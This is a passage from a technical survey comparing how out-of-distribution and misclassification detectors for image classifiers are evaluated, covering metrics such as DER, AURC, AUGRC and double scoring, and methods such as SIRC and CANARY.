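Guérin and colleagues, most of them in Toulouse, came to the rule from research on fault tolerance, where engineers add monitors to a system to stop errors before they spread. They call the task out-of-model-scope detection. The scope of a classifier f is the set of inputs on which it is right:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

where Ω(x) is the true answer for input x. The perfect detector keeps everything in D_f and rejects everything else. Replace the network and the scope changes, and the perfect detector changes with it. The rule for new classes is also the same as in the human-centric evaluation, since no image of a new class can lie within the scope.

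Their main argument is that detecting unfamiliar images seems to be an unnecessary proxy if the aim is to stop wrong answers. Researchers often use a proxy when the task they care about is too hard to measure, and they adopted this one in the belief that a network has learned what its training data contained. But researchers can measure errors directly by running the classifier on the labeled test sets. The argument doesn't apply to the botanists, who want to find the new classes.

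Guérin and colleagues measured how well rejecting out-of-distribution images substitutes for rejecting a classifier's errors. They simulated a perfect out-of-distribution detector, which keeps every test image from the classifier's own dataset and rejects every image from elsewhere. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN as the known datasets, with two networks for each. In the 18 experiments with new classes, the detector caught a median of less than 93% of the classifier's errors. The errors it missed were all misclassified test images from the classifier's own dataset.

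The size of that gap depends on the test as well as the detector. A classifier that is 93% accurate on 10,000 known-class images makes 700 errors on them. If the test also has 10,000 new-class images, all of which the classifier gets wrong, those 700 are 6.5% of all the errors. With only 1,000 new-class images, they are 41%. The experiment shows that a detector with a perfect score on new classes still misses real errors, but the share it misses depends on how often new classes appear.

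Guérin and colleagues also fitted a detector without the training images that the classifier gets wrong, which researchers normally include. The detector, Outside-the-Box, draws boxes around the features of the training images and rejects whatever falls outside them, so a few stray images can stretch a box a long way. Leaving out the misclassified images raised the share of errors it caught from 75% to 77%, averaged over 54 combinations of dataset and network. The share of its rejections that were justified fell by a slight but statistically significant amount, though it still rounded to 68%. The gain is small, but the change takes no extra effort. Guérin and colleagues suggest leaving out the same images when choosing a threshold, as Zhu and colleagues do in their first step.

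Other researchers have since adopted the rule. Averly (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, also treated the deployed classifier's mistakes as what a detector should reject. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, used the rule to study thresholds. Most recently, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, applied it to software that finds the runway in images taken during landing. Three members of the Toulouse group worked on both the threshold study and the runway study, so these papers provide less independent support than they seem to.

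Dario and colleagues have also softened the position. They hold that the aim of every monitor is to reject wrong predictions, but they divide the job among three kinds of monitor. One checks whether the aircraft is within the conditions the system was designed for, another looks for images unlike the training data, and a third watches the model for signs of failure. On this view, looking for unfamiliar inputs is one useful way to catch errors, and all three can share the same safety measures.

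### What else changes the DER

A low DER can come from a good detector, but it can also come from an accurate classifier, a convenient mix of test images or a lucky threshold. Rewriting the formula shows how. Let a be the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly, r the share of those right answers that the detector rejects, and k the share of wrong answers that it keeps. Then:

DER = a·r + (1 − a)·k

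A detector that rejects 5% of right answers and keeps half of the wrong ones has a DER on known classes of 15.8% with a classifier that is 76% accurate, and 13.1% with one that is 82% accurate, although it separates right answers from wrong ones equally well in both cases. Whenever the share of wrong answers kept is larger than the share of right answers rejected, as it is for most detectors at these thresholds, a more accurate classifier lowers the DER even if the detector does not improve. Zhu and colleagues report that more accurate classifiers tend to have lower error rates, with some exceptions, but part of that tendency comes from the formula.

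The mix of test images matters even more. The invented detector A, which keeps 40% of new-class images, had a DER of 22% with 100 known-class and 100 new-class images. Its DER would be 7% with 10 new-class images and 37% with 1,000. Nobody knows the right proportion for a camera on a real road. Zhu and colleagues give each of their eight sets equal weight, so half of the average comes from images that a detector should always reject. With a ResNet-50 that gets 76% of validation images right and does no better on altered ones, a detector that rejected everything would average at most 38%, compared with at least 62% for one that kept everything. Because a system that never answers is useless even with the lower average, an average DER needs to be read beside the results for the separate sets.

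A stricter threshold lets through fewer wrong answers but withholds more right ones. With a ResNet-50 and MSP, moving from DER99 to the stricter threshold of DER95 lowers the error on iNaturalist from 23.7% to 10.5% but raises it on the validation set from 18.8% to 20.4%. DER also counts both errors equally, though few applications would treat them as equally bad. In safety engineering terms, withholding a right answer makes a system less available, while letting through a wrong one makes it less safe.

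Dang and colleagues complain that researchers have neglected the threshold because measures such as AUROC don't require them to choose one. A high AUROC means that a good threshold exists, but researchers still have to find it. Dang and colleagues first tuned thresholds by maximising F1, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of rejections that are justified. In 116 of 864 runs, the resulting threshold rejected every test image. They blame the uneven mix of images used for tuning, since rejecting every image gives a good F1 when most of them deserve rejection. They then tried balancing the mix and using a different measure.

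Zhu and colleagues avoid this problem because they set their threshold at a fixed quantile of training scores, which doesn't depend on the test data. But neither the 1st nor the 5th percentile is inherently the right choice for a given application, so they report both.

They accept that a detector's results depend on the classifier. In their experiments, a detector that did well with one network could fail almost completely with another, and they conclude that the choice of network should be "an integral part of the proposed method". Anyone who installs such a system installs a classifier and a detector together, and the user receives their combined output. From that point of view, it is reasonable for a better classifier to get a better score, since it leaves fewer wrong answers to catch.

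A researcher who has invented a new detector needs to know how much of an improvement is due to the detector, and so has to keep the classifier and the test images the same throughout the comparison. The value of a is then fixed, and any difference in DER comes from r and k.

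## The view that new classes and wrong answers need two separate scores

Under a correctness-based evaluation, a detector has to reject both images of new classes and images of known classes that the classifier gets wrong. Several groups accept both goals but doubt that any of the usual scores can find both kinds of image. They want to measure separately whether an image shows a known class and whether the classifier's answer is likely to be right.

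### Why one signal falls short

*Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) tests the usual detectors on selective classification, an older field in which a classifier may decline to answer when it is unsure, with new-class images added to the test. With a ResNet-50 trained on 200 ImageNet classes, and iNaturalist as the new classes, the energy score beat MSP under the new-class evaluation. But energy was no better than MSP at separating new-class images from correctly classified ones, and it was worse at separating wrong answers from right ones. Its whole advantage came from giving misclassified images higher scores, much as the invented detector B did.

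Their explanation is that training pushes the softmax output towards the true probability of each known class, so a score based on that output should reflect the chance of a wrong answer. Detectors that use the logits or features instead to find new classes lose some of this information.

The opposite failure is also possible. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (Franc, Prusa and Paplham, 2023) illustrates both failures with single numbers in place of images. Three known classes follow normal distributions around −1, 1 and 3, and a new class clusters tightly around 3. If a number near 3 comes from a known class, it almost certainly comes from the third, but it may well be new. A detector that scores only the chance of a misclassification keeps such numbers, and it can't keep 70% of the known examples without also keeping more than 20% of the new ones. A detector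 that scores only whether a number is new can meet both targets, but it also keeps numbers around 0, where the classifier can't reliably tell the first two classes apart. As a result, 15.7% of the known examples it keeps have wrong labels. A weighted sum of the two scores lowers this to 13.3%.

### Two signals in one score

Xia and Bouganis proposed SIRC (softmax information retaining combination), which adjusts MSP with a second signal, S₂, taken from the features. For S₂ they tried the summed size of the activations, and also the part of the feature vector outside the main training directions, which ViM uses too. With MSP as the first signal, the score is:

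SIRC(x) = −(1 − MSP(x)) × (1 + exp[−b(S₂(x) − a)])

In SIRC, a is three standard deviations below the average S₂ of known-class images, and b is one divided by the standard deviation. The second bracket is then close to 1 for an ordinary image, so SIRC ranks ordinary images almost exactly as MSP does. The bracket grows quickly once S₂ falls below a. If an image's S₂ is five standard deviations below average, the bracket is 8.4, and an image like this with an MSP of 0.90 gets the same SIRC score as an ordinary image with an MSP of 0.20.

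SIRC multiplies the gap between the MSP and 1, so it has little effect when the classifier is nearly certain. An image with an MSP of 0.999 and the same unusual S₂ scores like an ordinary image with an MSP of 0.992, and would be accepted at most thresholds.

Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, worked out what the best rule would be if the true probabilities were known. It rejects an image when

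w₁ × (1 − p(x)) + w₂ × p_new(x) / p_known(x) > t

where p(x) is the true probability of the likeliest known class and the ratio compares how common such an image is among new and known classes. The weights and the threshold t depend on the costs of each kind of mistake and on how many images the system may reject. This rule adds where SIRC multiplies, so strong evidence of a new class can overrule any amount of confidence. Nobody has the true probabilities, so the practical version, the plug-in rule, puts existing scores in their place, such as MSP for the first term and one of SIRC's feature signals for the second.

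Narasimhan and colleagues tested the plug-in rule with a ResNet-101 on ImageNet, weighting an accepted new-class image three times as heavily as an accepted misclassification. With the ViM-style signal, it had the lowest average risk on five of eight new-class sets but did worse than plain MSP on the other three. The theorem guarantees a good result only when the inserted scores are close to the true quantities.

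Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, proved a similar result for a developer who fixes the share of known-class images to keep. They also give the weight explicitly. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad and the system must keep 95% of known-class images, the likelihood ratio gets a weight of 0.95 relative to the chance of a wrong answer.

These theorems count against the strongest version of the two-score view, because one number per image is enough if it combines the right two signals. The second signal is hard to obtain, since Franc and colleagues also proved that no method can learn a near-optimal rule for every possible set of new classes from known-class images alone. Their method therefore trains on an unlabelled mixture of known and new images, of the kind a deployed camera might record. With this training, the weighted sum scored 6.4% on their combined measure of risk on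 SSB-hard, compared with 17.5% for MSP, but the training mixture included other images from SSB-hard. When they used ordinary detectors for the second signal, SIRC sometimes beat the weighted sum.

### Two scores with two thresholds

The most recent proposal leaves the scores uncombined. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, give each image one score for whether it shows a known class and another for whether the answer is right, with a threshold for each. The system keeps the answer only if the image passes both. The accept set is

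A = {x : S_known(x) ≥ t₁ and S_right(x) ≥ t₂}

They adapt two standard measures to this rule and put DS, for "double scoring", in front of their names. Suppose the test has T known-class images, and the system keeps R right answers, W wrong answers on known classes and U images of new classes. Precision is the share of kept answers that are right, R / (R + W + U). Recall is R / T. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, and DS-F1 is its highest value over all pairs of thresholds:

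DS-F1 = max over t₁, t₂ of 2R / (R + W + U + T)

An invented test with 80 right answers, 20 wrong ones and 100 new-class images shows what a second threshold can do:

| Rule | Right kept | Wrong kept | New kept | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S_right only | 70 | 5 | 35 | 64% | 70% | 67% |
| S_known only | 76 | 18 | 30 | 61% | 76% | 68% |
| Both | 68 | 5 | 12 | 80% | 68% | 74% |

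Each score alone lets through about a third of the new-class images, but mostly different ones, so only 12 pass both. The gain from using both scores depends on this small overlap, since F1 would have been 67% if the same 30 images had passed both thresholds.

Recall's denominator includes all known-class images, even those the classifier gets wrong, so a perfect detector still can't reach a DS-F1 of 100%. If the classifier is 77% accurate, the maximum is 87%. Like DER, DS-F1 therefore rises with the classifier's accuracy, and it also depends on the mix of test images.

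The second measure, DS-AURC, adapts AURC, which averages the error rate among kept images over all thresholds, so lower is better. Coverage is the share of known-class images kept, u = (R + W) / T, and the risk is (W + U) / (R + W + U). In the bottom row of the table, coverage is 73% and the risk is 20%. Many pairs of thresholds can give the same coverage, and DS-AURC uses the pair with the lowest risk at each level:

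DS-AURC = ∫₀¹ min{risk(t₁, t₂) : coverage(t₁, t₂) = u} du

Requiring an image to pass two thresholds is one way of combining two scores, but it isn't the best way when the scores are ideal. It rejects an image that narrowly misses one threshold, however well the image does on the other, whereas a sum lets a strong score make up for a weak one. Two thresholds aren't the best way to maximise F1 either. The rule that does so keeps an image when a single number, the probability that the answer is right, exceeds half of the best achievable F1.

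A better reason to keep the scores separate is that they can show why the system rejected an image, which the botanists using the plant classifier would need to know. A combined score loses that information. But keeping it doesn't improve a system's DS-F1 or DS-AURC, because both metrics count a rejected image the same way whichever threshold it failed.

### Results on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

Li, Sha and colleagues used OpenOOD's near and far test sets. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 three times and averaged the results, and for ImageNet they used DeiT-B, a transformer network with 82% accuracy. MSP was always the score for right answers, and they paired it with a range of other detectors. These are the DeiT-B results, with AURC and DS-AURC multiplied by 1,000:

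| Detector | Alone, near | Alone, far | With MSP, near | With MSP, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 241 | 98 | 241 | 98 |
| Energy score | 356 | 214 | 241 | 98 |
| GradNorm | 532 | 454 | 241 | 98 |
| ReAct | 291 | 132 | 239 | 93 |
| ViM | 300 | 140 | 232 | 82 |
| KNN | 261 | 103 | 229 | 79 |
| Mahalanobis | 252 | 99 | 226 | 77 |

The relevant comparison for double scoring is with MSP alone, in the top row. Adding Mahalanobis to MSP helps most, lowering the figure by 6% for near classes and 21% for far ones. Mahalanobis alone is slightly worse than MSP, so it must be detecting images that MSP misses. Adding energy or GradNorm to MSP gives no improvement. Every detector does improve on its own result when paired with MSP, which Li, Sha and colleagues present as a consistent advantage of double scoring.

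Adding a second score barely helps at the best single operating point. MSP alone has an F1 of 70.55% for near classes and 79.05% for far ones, and pairing it with Mahalanobis raises these to 70.56% and 79.26%. The improvement in DS-AURC comes from other levels of coverage, so its value to a developer depends on how many images the system can reject and still be useful.

The MSP-based versions of SIRC and the plug-in rule did slightly worse than MSP alone on DeiT-B, at 244 to 245 for near classes and 102 to 103 for far ones. This doesn't show that two thresholds are better than one combined score, because SIRC and the plug-in rule used different feature signals, with settings fixed in advance, while the double-scoring results use the best thresholds for the test images. A weighted sum of MSP and Mahalanobis would be the natural comparison, but Li, Sha and colleagues don't report one.

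### Why far classes benefit more

A second score can help only by rejecting images that MSP would keep. Far new classes often look very different from the training images, so a feature-based score can detect them even when the classifier is confident. Near classes can share most of their features with a known class, as dogs did with cats in the experiment by Li, Lu and colleagues, and then no threshold on a feature-based score can separate the two.

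The ResNet-18 shows the same pattern. The best pairing lowers MSP's figure by 3% for near classes, from 202 to 196, and by 15% for far ones, from 368 to 313. For ImageNet, the pattern is partly a result of the test's design, because the near sets are the ones on which existing detectors did poorly.

The difference is smaller with a stronger network. Li, Sha and colleagues also fine-tuned DINOv3 ViT-L/16, a large pre-trained transformer that reached 87% accuracy on ImageNet. Pairing MSP with ReAct lowered the near figure by 13%, from 168 to 146, and the far figure by 18%, from 48 to 39. Better features may help with near classes too, though two ImageNet networks are too few to establish a trend.

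### A guarantee that is not evidence

Li, Sha and colleagues prove that DS-F1 can never be lower than the F1 of either score alone, and that DS-AURC can never be higher than the corresponding AURC. If one threshold is set so low that every image passes, only the other score affects the decision. The search over pairs of thresholds therefore includes every single-score rule, so the best pair is at least as good as the best single threshold.

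The same would be true if the second score were a random number. They write that the guarantee "ensures that adopting double scoring never worsens evaluation outcomes". That is true of the evaluation but not of a system in use. Both measures set thresholds using the labels of the test images, and DS-AURC can use a different pair at every level of coverage. A developer has to choose one pair beforehand, and a badly chosen second threshold can reject more right answers than wrong ones.

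The Mahalanobis gain is still too large to attribute to this search alone. With the same choice of thresholds, Energy and GradNorm improved on MSP by less than one point, while Mahalanobis improved on it by 15 points for near classes and 21 for far ones. The second score evidently contains useful information, but it is uncertain how much of it a developer could use without seeing the test labels.

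One experiment addresses this directly. Li, Sha and colleagues chose thresholds for a CIFAR-100 classifier on validation images, with CIFAR-10 as the new classes, and then applied them to a test with MNIST digits as the new classes. ReAct was the second score. The figures are F1 in percent:

| Rule | Thresholds from validation images | Best thresholds for the test |
|---|---|---|
| MSP only | 24.4 | 27.2 |
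| ReAct only | 24.9 | 30.3 |
| Both | 26.0 | 31.9 |

With thresholds fixed in advance, two scores still do better than one, by 1.1 percentage points. This is the fairest evidence for the proposal, but it covers only one choice of second score and one change of new classes, with no indication of variation between runs. Finding the right threshold matters more here than adding a score. ReAct alone would gain 5.4 points from a better threshold, and the pair loses 5.9 points because its thresholds were chosen using different new classes.

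All these figures are far below the F1 of 57% to 67% that MSP gets in the main CIFAR-100 results, probably because of the mix of images. Franc and colleagues describe OpenOOD's test sets as having 9,000 CIFAR-100 images and 70,000 MNIST digits. With a 77% accurate classifier, a system that kept every image would have an F1 of 16% on that mix, compared with 52% if there were only 9,000 new-class images. The main far result also includes three smaller sets, which presumably raise the average. The F1 on the validation images was also low, between 31.5% and 33.2%, and Zhang and colleagues set aside only 1,000 CIFAR-100 images for validation. The imbalance probably also explains why MSP has a lower F1 for far classes than for near ones on CIFAR-100, although far classes should be easier to detect.

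Another comparison by Li, Sha and colleagues can't be right as it stands. To justify using MSP as the score for right answers, they tried other detectors in that role. On CIFAR-100, ViM for known classes and MSP for right answers gave a DS-AURC of 198 for near classes and 321 for far ones. With the roles swapped, the figures were 673 and 684. But by their definition an image has to pass both thresholds, so the swap should change nothing. The swapped figures are also much worse than those for MSP alone, which their proof rules out. This may be because the program searched a range of thresholds that suits MSP but not ViM. The main results don't have this problem, but the comparison gives no reason to prefer MSP as the score for right answers.

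### Improving the classifier with SURE+

Li, Sha and colleagues also propose SURE+, a way of training the classifier to produce more useful scores. It simplifies an earlier method called SURE. SURE+ blends pairs of training images and mixes others with pictures of textures. It also favours solutions that change little when the network's weights shift slightly, and the final network uses a running average of the weights.

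On CIFAR-100, SURE+ raised accuracy from 77.3% to 81.7%. With MSP as the only score, DS-AURC fell from 202 to 173 for near classes and from 368 to 314 for far ones. The near figure is well below the 196 that the best pair of scores reached with ordinary training, and the far figure is about the same as the best pair's 313. Adding KNN as a second score with SURE+ left the near figure at 173 but lowered the far one to 253.

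On DINOv3, SURE+ with MSP alone reached 156 and 38, compared with 168 and 48 after ordinary fine-tuning. Adding ReAct lowered the SURE+ figures to 145 and 32. SURE+ wasn't the best recipe for every pairing. With Mahalanobis as the second score, PixMix, an older method that also mixes in other pictures, had a near figure of 140, compared with 155 for SURE+. Some of the improvement from SURE+ comes from higher accuracy.

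## Whether a detector should reject misclassified images of known classes

The main argument for rejecting misclassified images of known classes is that a wrong answer does the same harm whatever caused it. If a classifier labels a malignant mole harmless, the patient is no better off because malignant moles were one of its known classes. A detector that rejects only images of new classes lets these mistakes through even when it works perfectly. In the simulation by Guérin and colleagues, such a detector missed a median of more than 7% of the classifiers' errors.

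One main objection is that the images to reject would differ from one classifier to the next. Some detectors alter the classifier, for example by training it with a different loss, so each of these would have its own test set. The other is that new classes and hard images require different responses. The botanists need to add a new species to the list, but may need only a better photograph of a blurred daisy.

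The difference in response matters only if the system can act on it. A system that only withholds the answer and passes the image to a person does the same thing in both cases. The objection about differing tests applies to detectors that involve training the classifier, since this can change which images it misclassifies. Detectors that don't change the classifier's answers, such as MSP, the energy score and Mahalanobis, are all tested on the same mistakes when they use the same classifier.

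### Three faults in the usual tests

An early comparison, *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022), tested nine confidence scores on six medical image datasets. None consistently beat the softmax baseline at finding the classifier's mistakes. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) asked why so many published methods had seemed to do better. They identified four fields whose researchers all claim to prevent silent failures but test their methods differently: misclassification detection, out-of-distribution detection, selective classification and uncertainty quantification. They described three pitfalls and derived a requirement from each.

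The fields use incompatible measures. Research on misclassification usually reports an AUROC with right answers as positives and wrong answers as negatives, which does not reflect how many mistakes the classifier makes. Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 images right and its detector has an AUROC of 80%. Retraining the classifier for a new detector turns ten right answers into wrong ones, and all ten get very low scores. If the old mistakes rank as before, the AUROC rises to 90%, although the classifier now makes twice as many errors. Research on uncertainty often uses measures that apply only to probabilities, which excludes scores like the Mahalanobis distance. Jaeger and colleagues therefore require a single measure that works for any score and accounts for the score's effect on the classifier.

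They also object that tests of detectors cover few causes of failure and mostly leave out altered images. They require tests to cover a varied set of causes.

The last pitfall is that benchmarks for out-of-distribution detection do not match its stated purpose. If the aim is to catch a classifier's wrong answers, whether an image counts as a failure should depend on whether the classifier gets it wrong. Jaeger and colleagues make an exception for anomaly detection, where there may be no classifier.

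### AURC on five images

The measure they chose is AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, which came from selective classification but was not the main measure even there. To compute AURC, sort the images by score, keep one more at a time, and average the risk, which is again the share of kept answers that are wrong. Coverage now counts all images, not only those of known classes. Here is an example with five images:

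| Images kept | Answer on the last one added | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 20% | 0% |
| 2 | Right | 40% | 0% |
| 3 | Wrong | 60% | 33% |
| 4 | Right | 80% | 25% |
| 5 | Wrong | 100% | 40% |

AURC = (0 + 0 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 2/5) / 5 ≈ 0.197

The published code joins the points with straight lines, which gives a lower value for five images but nearly the same value for thousands. A better detector that put both wrong answers last would lower AURC to 0.130. A better classifier that got the fifth image right would lower it to 0.157 with the order unchanged. AURC therefore depends on both how well the classifier avoids mistakes and how well the detector identifies them.

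AURC settles some comparisons that AUROC leaves open. On CIFAR-100, Jaeger and colleagues measured an AUROC of 88.9% for ConfidNet, a second network trained to estimate the probability that the classifier gave to the true class. MSP averaged over 50 runs with random parts of the network switched off (Monte Carlo dropout) reached 87.5%. But the classifier with dropout was more accurate (75.5% against 73.3%) and had a lower (better) AURC, 0.067 against 0.073.

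AURC addresses the objection about differing tests because it evaluates the classifier and detector as one system. Jaeger and colleagues also use the same type of network and, with some exceptions, the same training for all the scores they compare, to keep unrelated differences from affecting the results.

### The FD-Shifts study

Jaeger and colleagues' benchmark, FD-Shifts, has six datasets: house numbers (SVHN), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, wildlife photographs (iWildCam), tissue images from several hospitals (CAMELYON-17) and ImageNet photographs grouped into broad classes (BREEDS). Besides ordinary test images, it includes corrupted images, images of new classes and what they call sub-class shifts. In a sub-class shift, the image shows an unfamiliar variety of a known class, such as a new breed, or comes from a new place, such as another hospital.

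They compared twelve scores on convolutional networks and nine on a vision transformer. These are some of the CIFAR-100 results, as AURC multiplied by 1,000. The first four columns of figures are for the convolutional network and the last two for the transformer:

| Test images | MSP | MSP with dropout | Highest logit | ConfidNet | MSP, transformer | Mahalanobis, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
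| Ordinary | 70 | 67 | 88 | 73 | 14 | 21 |
| Unseen sub-classes | 230 | 217 | 233 | 232 | 70 | 158 |
| Corrupted | 289 | 269 | 312 | 290 | 69 | 83 |
| New: CIFAR-10 | 312 | 311 | 318 | 321 | 238 | 219 |
| New: SVHN | 533 | 546 | 544 | 552 | 456 | 470 |
| New: Tiny ImageNet | 321 | 318 | 270 | 285 | 255 | 222 |

No score from the literature beat MSP across the whole range. On new classes, the highest logit or the Mahalanobis distance is often better than MSP. With Tiny ImageNet as the new classes, the transformer's figure falls from 255 with MSP to 222 with Mahalanobis. But on unseen sub-classes, the Mahalanobis figure is more than twice that of MSP. A developer who picked Mahalanobis for its results on new classes would get a worse safeguard against the other errors.

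Jaeger and colleagues say that MSP, with or without dropout, was best or close to best on every ordinary test set. The tissue images are a partial exception. With the convolutional network, ConfidNet did better on them, with a figure of 5.0 compared with 10.1 for MSP and 6.9 for MSP with dropout. But results on this dataset varied a lot between training runs, and the transformer made so few mistakes that MSP's figure was only 0.09.

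### Why they leave misclassified images out of new-class tests

Jaeger and colleagues do not fully follow their own rule when they test detectors on new classes, because they remove the misclassified images of known classes from the test. They think the usual protocol is wrong to reward a detector for keeping those images, but penalising it for keeping them would mix two abilities in a test meant to measure only one. The detector is therefore scored only on whether it keeps correctly classified images and rejects new classes.

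Removing the misclassified images can change the ranking considerably. On iWildCam, with some animal classes held out as new, the highest logit averaged over dropout runs ranked first of nine transformer scores by AUROC under the usual protocol, but eighth after the removal. The entropy of the softmax output, which is high when the classifier spreads its probability over many classes, rose from seventh to first. On SVHN the ranking hardly changed, probably because the classifier was wrong on only 2% of ordinary test images, compared with 27% on iWildCam.

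Removing misclassified images of known classes before the test is a sensible way to measure new-class detection, but a system in use can't remove them beforehand. It has to reject both these images and images of new classes with the thresholds it has. A score can detect each kind well in separate tests and still need a different threshold for each, which is one reason to use two scores.

### AUGRC and the weight of confident mistakes

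AURC is also flawed because it gives too much weight to mistakes with high scores, as Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) showed in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*. Three of the four people behind FD-Shifts worked on this correction.

In the five-image example, the mistake in third place adds 0.157 to AURC and the one in last place adds 0.040. A mistake in first place would add 0.457. Mistakes ranked higher add more because risk is the share of kept images that are misclassified, and very few images are kept at low coverage. In a test of 10,000 images, a mistake on the top-ranked image adds about 14 times as much to AURC as one in the middle of the ranking.

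Traub and colleagues divide the number of wrong answers kept by the number of all images, including the rejected ones. They call this the generalised risk, and its average over all levels of coverage is AUGRC. For the five images it is (0 + 0 + 1/5 + 1/5 + 2/5) / 5 = 0.16. The top-ranked mistake among 10,000 now counts only twice as much as the middle one. AUGRC is the average rate at which wrong answers slip through, and for a large test it depends on just two quantities, the accuracy a and the AUROC for right against wrong answers:

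AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a × (1 − a) + (1 − a)² / 2

Improving either quantity always lowers AUGRC, but it doesn't always lower AURC. On CIFAR-10, DeepGamblers, which trains the classifier with an extra option to abstain, had both the more accurate classifier and the better ranking. Its AURC was still worse than that of the entropy score with dropout, because a few of its 446 mistakes were made with high confidence. The images in question were ambiguous or wrongly labelled, so the worse AURC was largely due to faults in the dataset.

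The correction changed the top three of the 13 scores on five of the six datasets. Traub and colleagues checked this on 500 random resamples of each test set, so the change is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of test images. The broader conclusion that no score consistently beats MSP still held, although adding dropout helped in most settings.

A better detector can lower only the first term of the formula. On CIFAR-100, MSP has an AUGRC of 0.055 with a classifier that is 75% accurate. The second term is 0.031, so more than half of the total would remain even if the detector ranked every right answer above every wrong one.

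### Why confident mistakes are hard to catch

*ViLU* (Lafon, Karmim and colleagues, 2025) includes examples of mistakes by CLIP, a vision-language model that compares an image with short texts naming the classes. CLIP labelled a mailbox "birdhouse" and a container ship "ocean liner", and its own confidence did not indicate either mistake.

A network's confidence and its answer come from the same calculation, so whatever makes it misclassify a mailbox as a birdhouse can also make its confidence high. If the mailbox and a real birdhouse produce the same logits, MSP, the energy score and any other formula that uses only the logits give both images the same score, and no threshold can keep one and reject the other. Confidence is still informative on average, because most classifiers have lower confidence when they are wrong.

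ViT-B/16, the transformer Shin and Kim (2026) use most in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, computes 768 features for each image. They explain that, to a first approximation, MSP responds to small changes in only one direction among these features for any given image. They also argue that no score computed from logits can tell confident mistakes from right answers. This is too strong for ViT-B/16 because, as they point out, its 1,000 logits can preserve all the information in the 768 features. The information is lost when the logits are reduced to a single number.

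Some of the loss comes from rounding error. When one logit is far enough above the rest, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the softmax probability to exactly 1, so the most confident predictions can no longer be ranked. Jaeger and colleagues found that switching to 64-bit arithmetic raised MSP's AUROC for a transformer on CIFAR-10 from 86% to 95%. A new score that beats a 32-bit MSP may do so only because it avoids this error.

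Detectors built to find new classes don't reliably identify misclassified images of known classes, even when they use the classifier's features. An image can have features typical of one known class and belong to another. Shin and Kim tested how well detector scores separate correct from incorrect predictions on 77 sets of corrupted, difficult or drawn images of ImageNet classes. With ViT-B/16, the average AUROC was 85% for MSP, 77% for the energy score, 71% for ViM, 49% for KNN and 42% for Mahalanobis.

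### How many wrong answers still pass

FPR95 can measure this directly if right answers count as positives and wrong answers as negatives. It is then the share of wrong answers that pass when the threshold keeps 95% of the right ones. Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient and General-Purpose Few-Shot Misclassification Detection for Vision-Language Models*, supply the first three rows of this table, and Lafon and colleagues the last two. All are for ImageNet:

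| Classifier | Score | AUROC | Wrong answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16, as released | MSP | 69.7% | 81.5% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, ordinary tuning | MSP | 82.8% | 69.4% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, tuning against overconfidence | MSP | 83.1% | 67.7% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, as released | MSP | 80.8% | 71.3% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, as released | ViLU, a second model | 89.5% | 47.4% |

The two results for CLIP as released differ by ten percentage points, although the networks are about the same size. A likely reason is the temperature, a number that divides the similarities before the softmax. Zeng and colleagues set it to 1 by default, whereas Lafon and colleagues used the value CLIP learned in training. The 81.5% may therefore make CLIP's own confidence look less useful than it is.

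The third row shows how little protection such a detector gives. That classifier is 72% accurate, so out of 1,000 images it gets 720 right and 280 wrong. At the chosen threshold, the system keeps 684 of the right answers and 189 of the wrong ones. About 22% of the answers it gives are therefore wrong, compared with 28% without a detector.

Misclassified images aren't necessarily easier to reject on smaller datasets. For convolutional networks trained from scratch, Zeng and colleagues report that MSP fails to reject 33% of misclassified images on CIFAR-10 and 62% on CIFAR-100. The lowest rates in their comparison are 29% and 59%.

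### Ways to catch more of them

The surest remedy is a classifier that makes fewer mistakes. In FD-Shifts, replacing the convolutional network with the transformer raised accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-100 images from 75% to 92% and lowered MSP's AURC from 0.070 to 0.014. Its AUROC rose only from 87% to 90%, so most of the improvement in AURC came from the classifier making fewer mistakes. This supports the view that misclassified images should be left to the people improving the classifier, but a classifier with 92% accuracy still gets about one image in twelve wrong.

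Ensembles, which average the outputs of several networks, can help when the networks make different mistakes. If they all confidently make the same mistake, the averaged output is confident too. FD-Shifts tested dropout, which imitates an ensemble with a single network. Dropout usually helped the convolutional networks, but not always the transformer. On tissue images from other hospitals, the transformer's AURC using MSP worsened from 0.063 without dropout to 0.304 with it. The dropout version was trained separately and was a worse classifier, with 61% accuracy on those images compared with 83% for the version without dropout.

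Another approach is to look in the features for information that MSP misses. CANARY, the method of Shin and Kim, removes the 512 directions in which the features of correctly classified training images vary most. These mainly separate the classes, and MSP already reflects that. In what remains, it measures the distance from the image to the 100th-nearest training image that the classifier correctly assigned to the predicted class. It then converts this distance and MSP into percentiles, s₁ for MSP and s₂ for the distance, by comparing them with correctly classified validation images, and combines them:

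Score = w × ln(s₁) + (1 − w) × ln(s₂)

The weight w, chosen on ordinary validation images, lay between 0.70 and 0.95, so MSP still has the most influence. CANARY matched or beat MSP in 382 of 385 tests across five networks, measured by AURC minus the best value possible at the classifier's accuracy. The gains were small. Average AUROC rose from 85.4% to 85.5% with ViT-B/16 and from 83.2% to 84.1% with EfficientNet-B4, where MSP was weakest. CANARY can't detect an image that looks typical of the wrong class in every respect.

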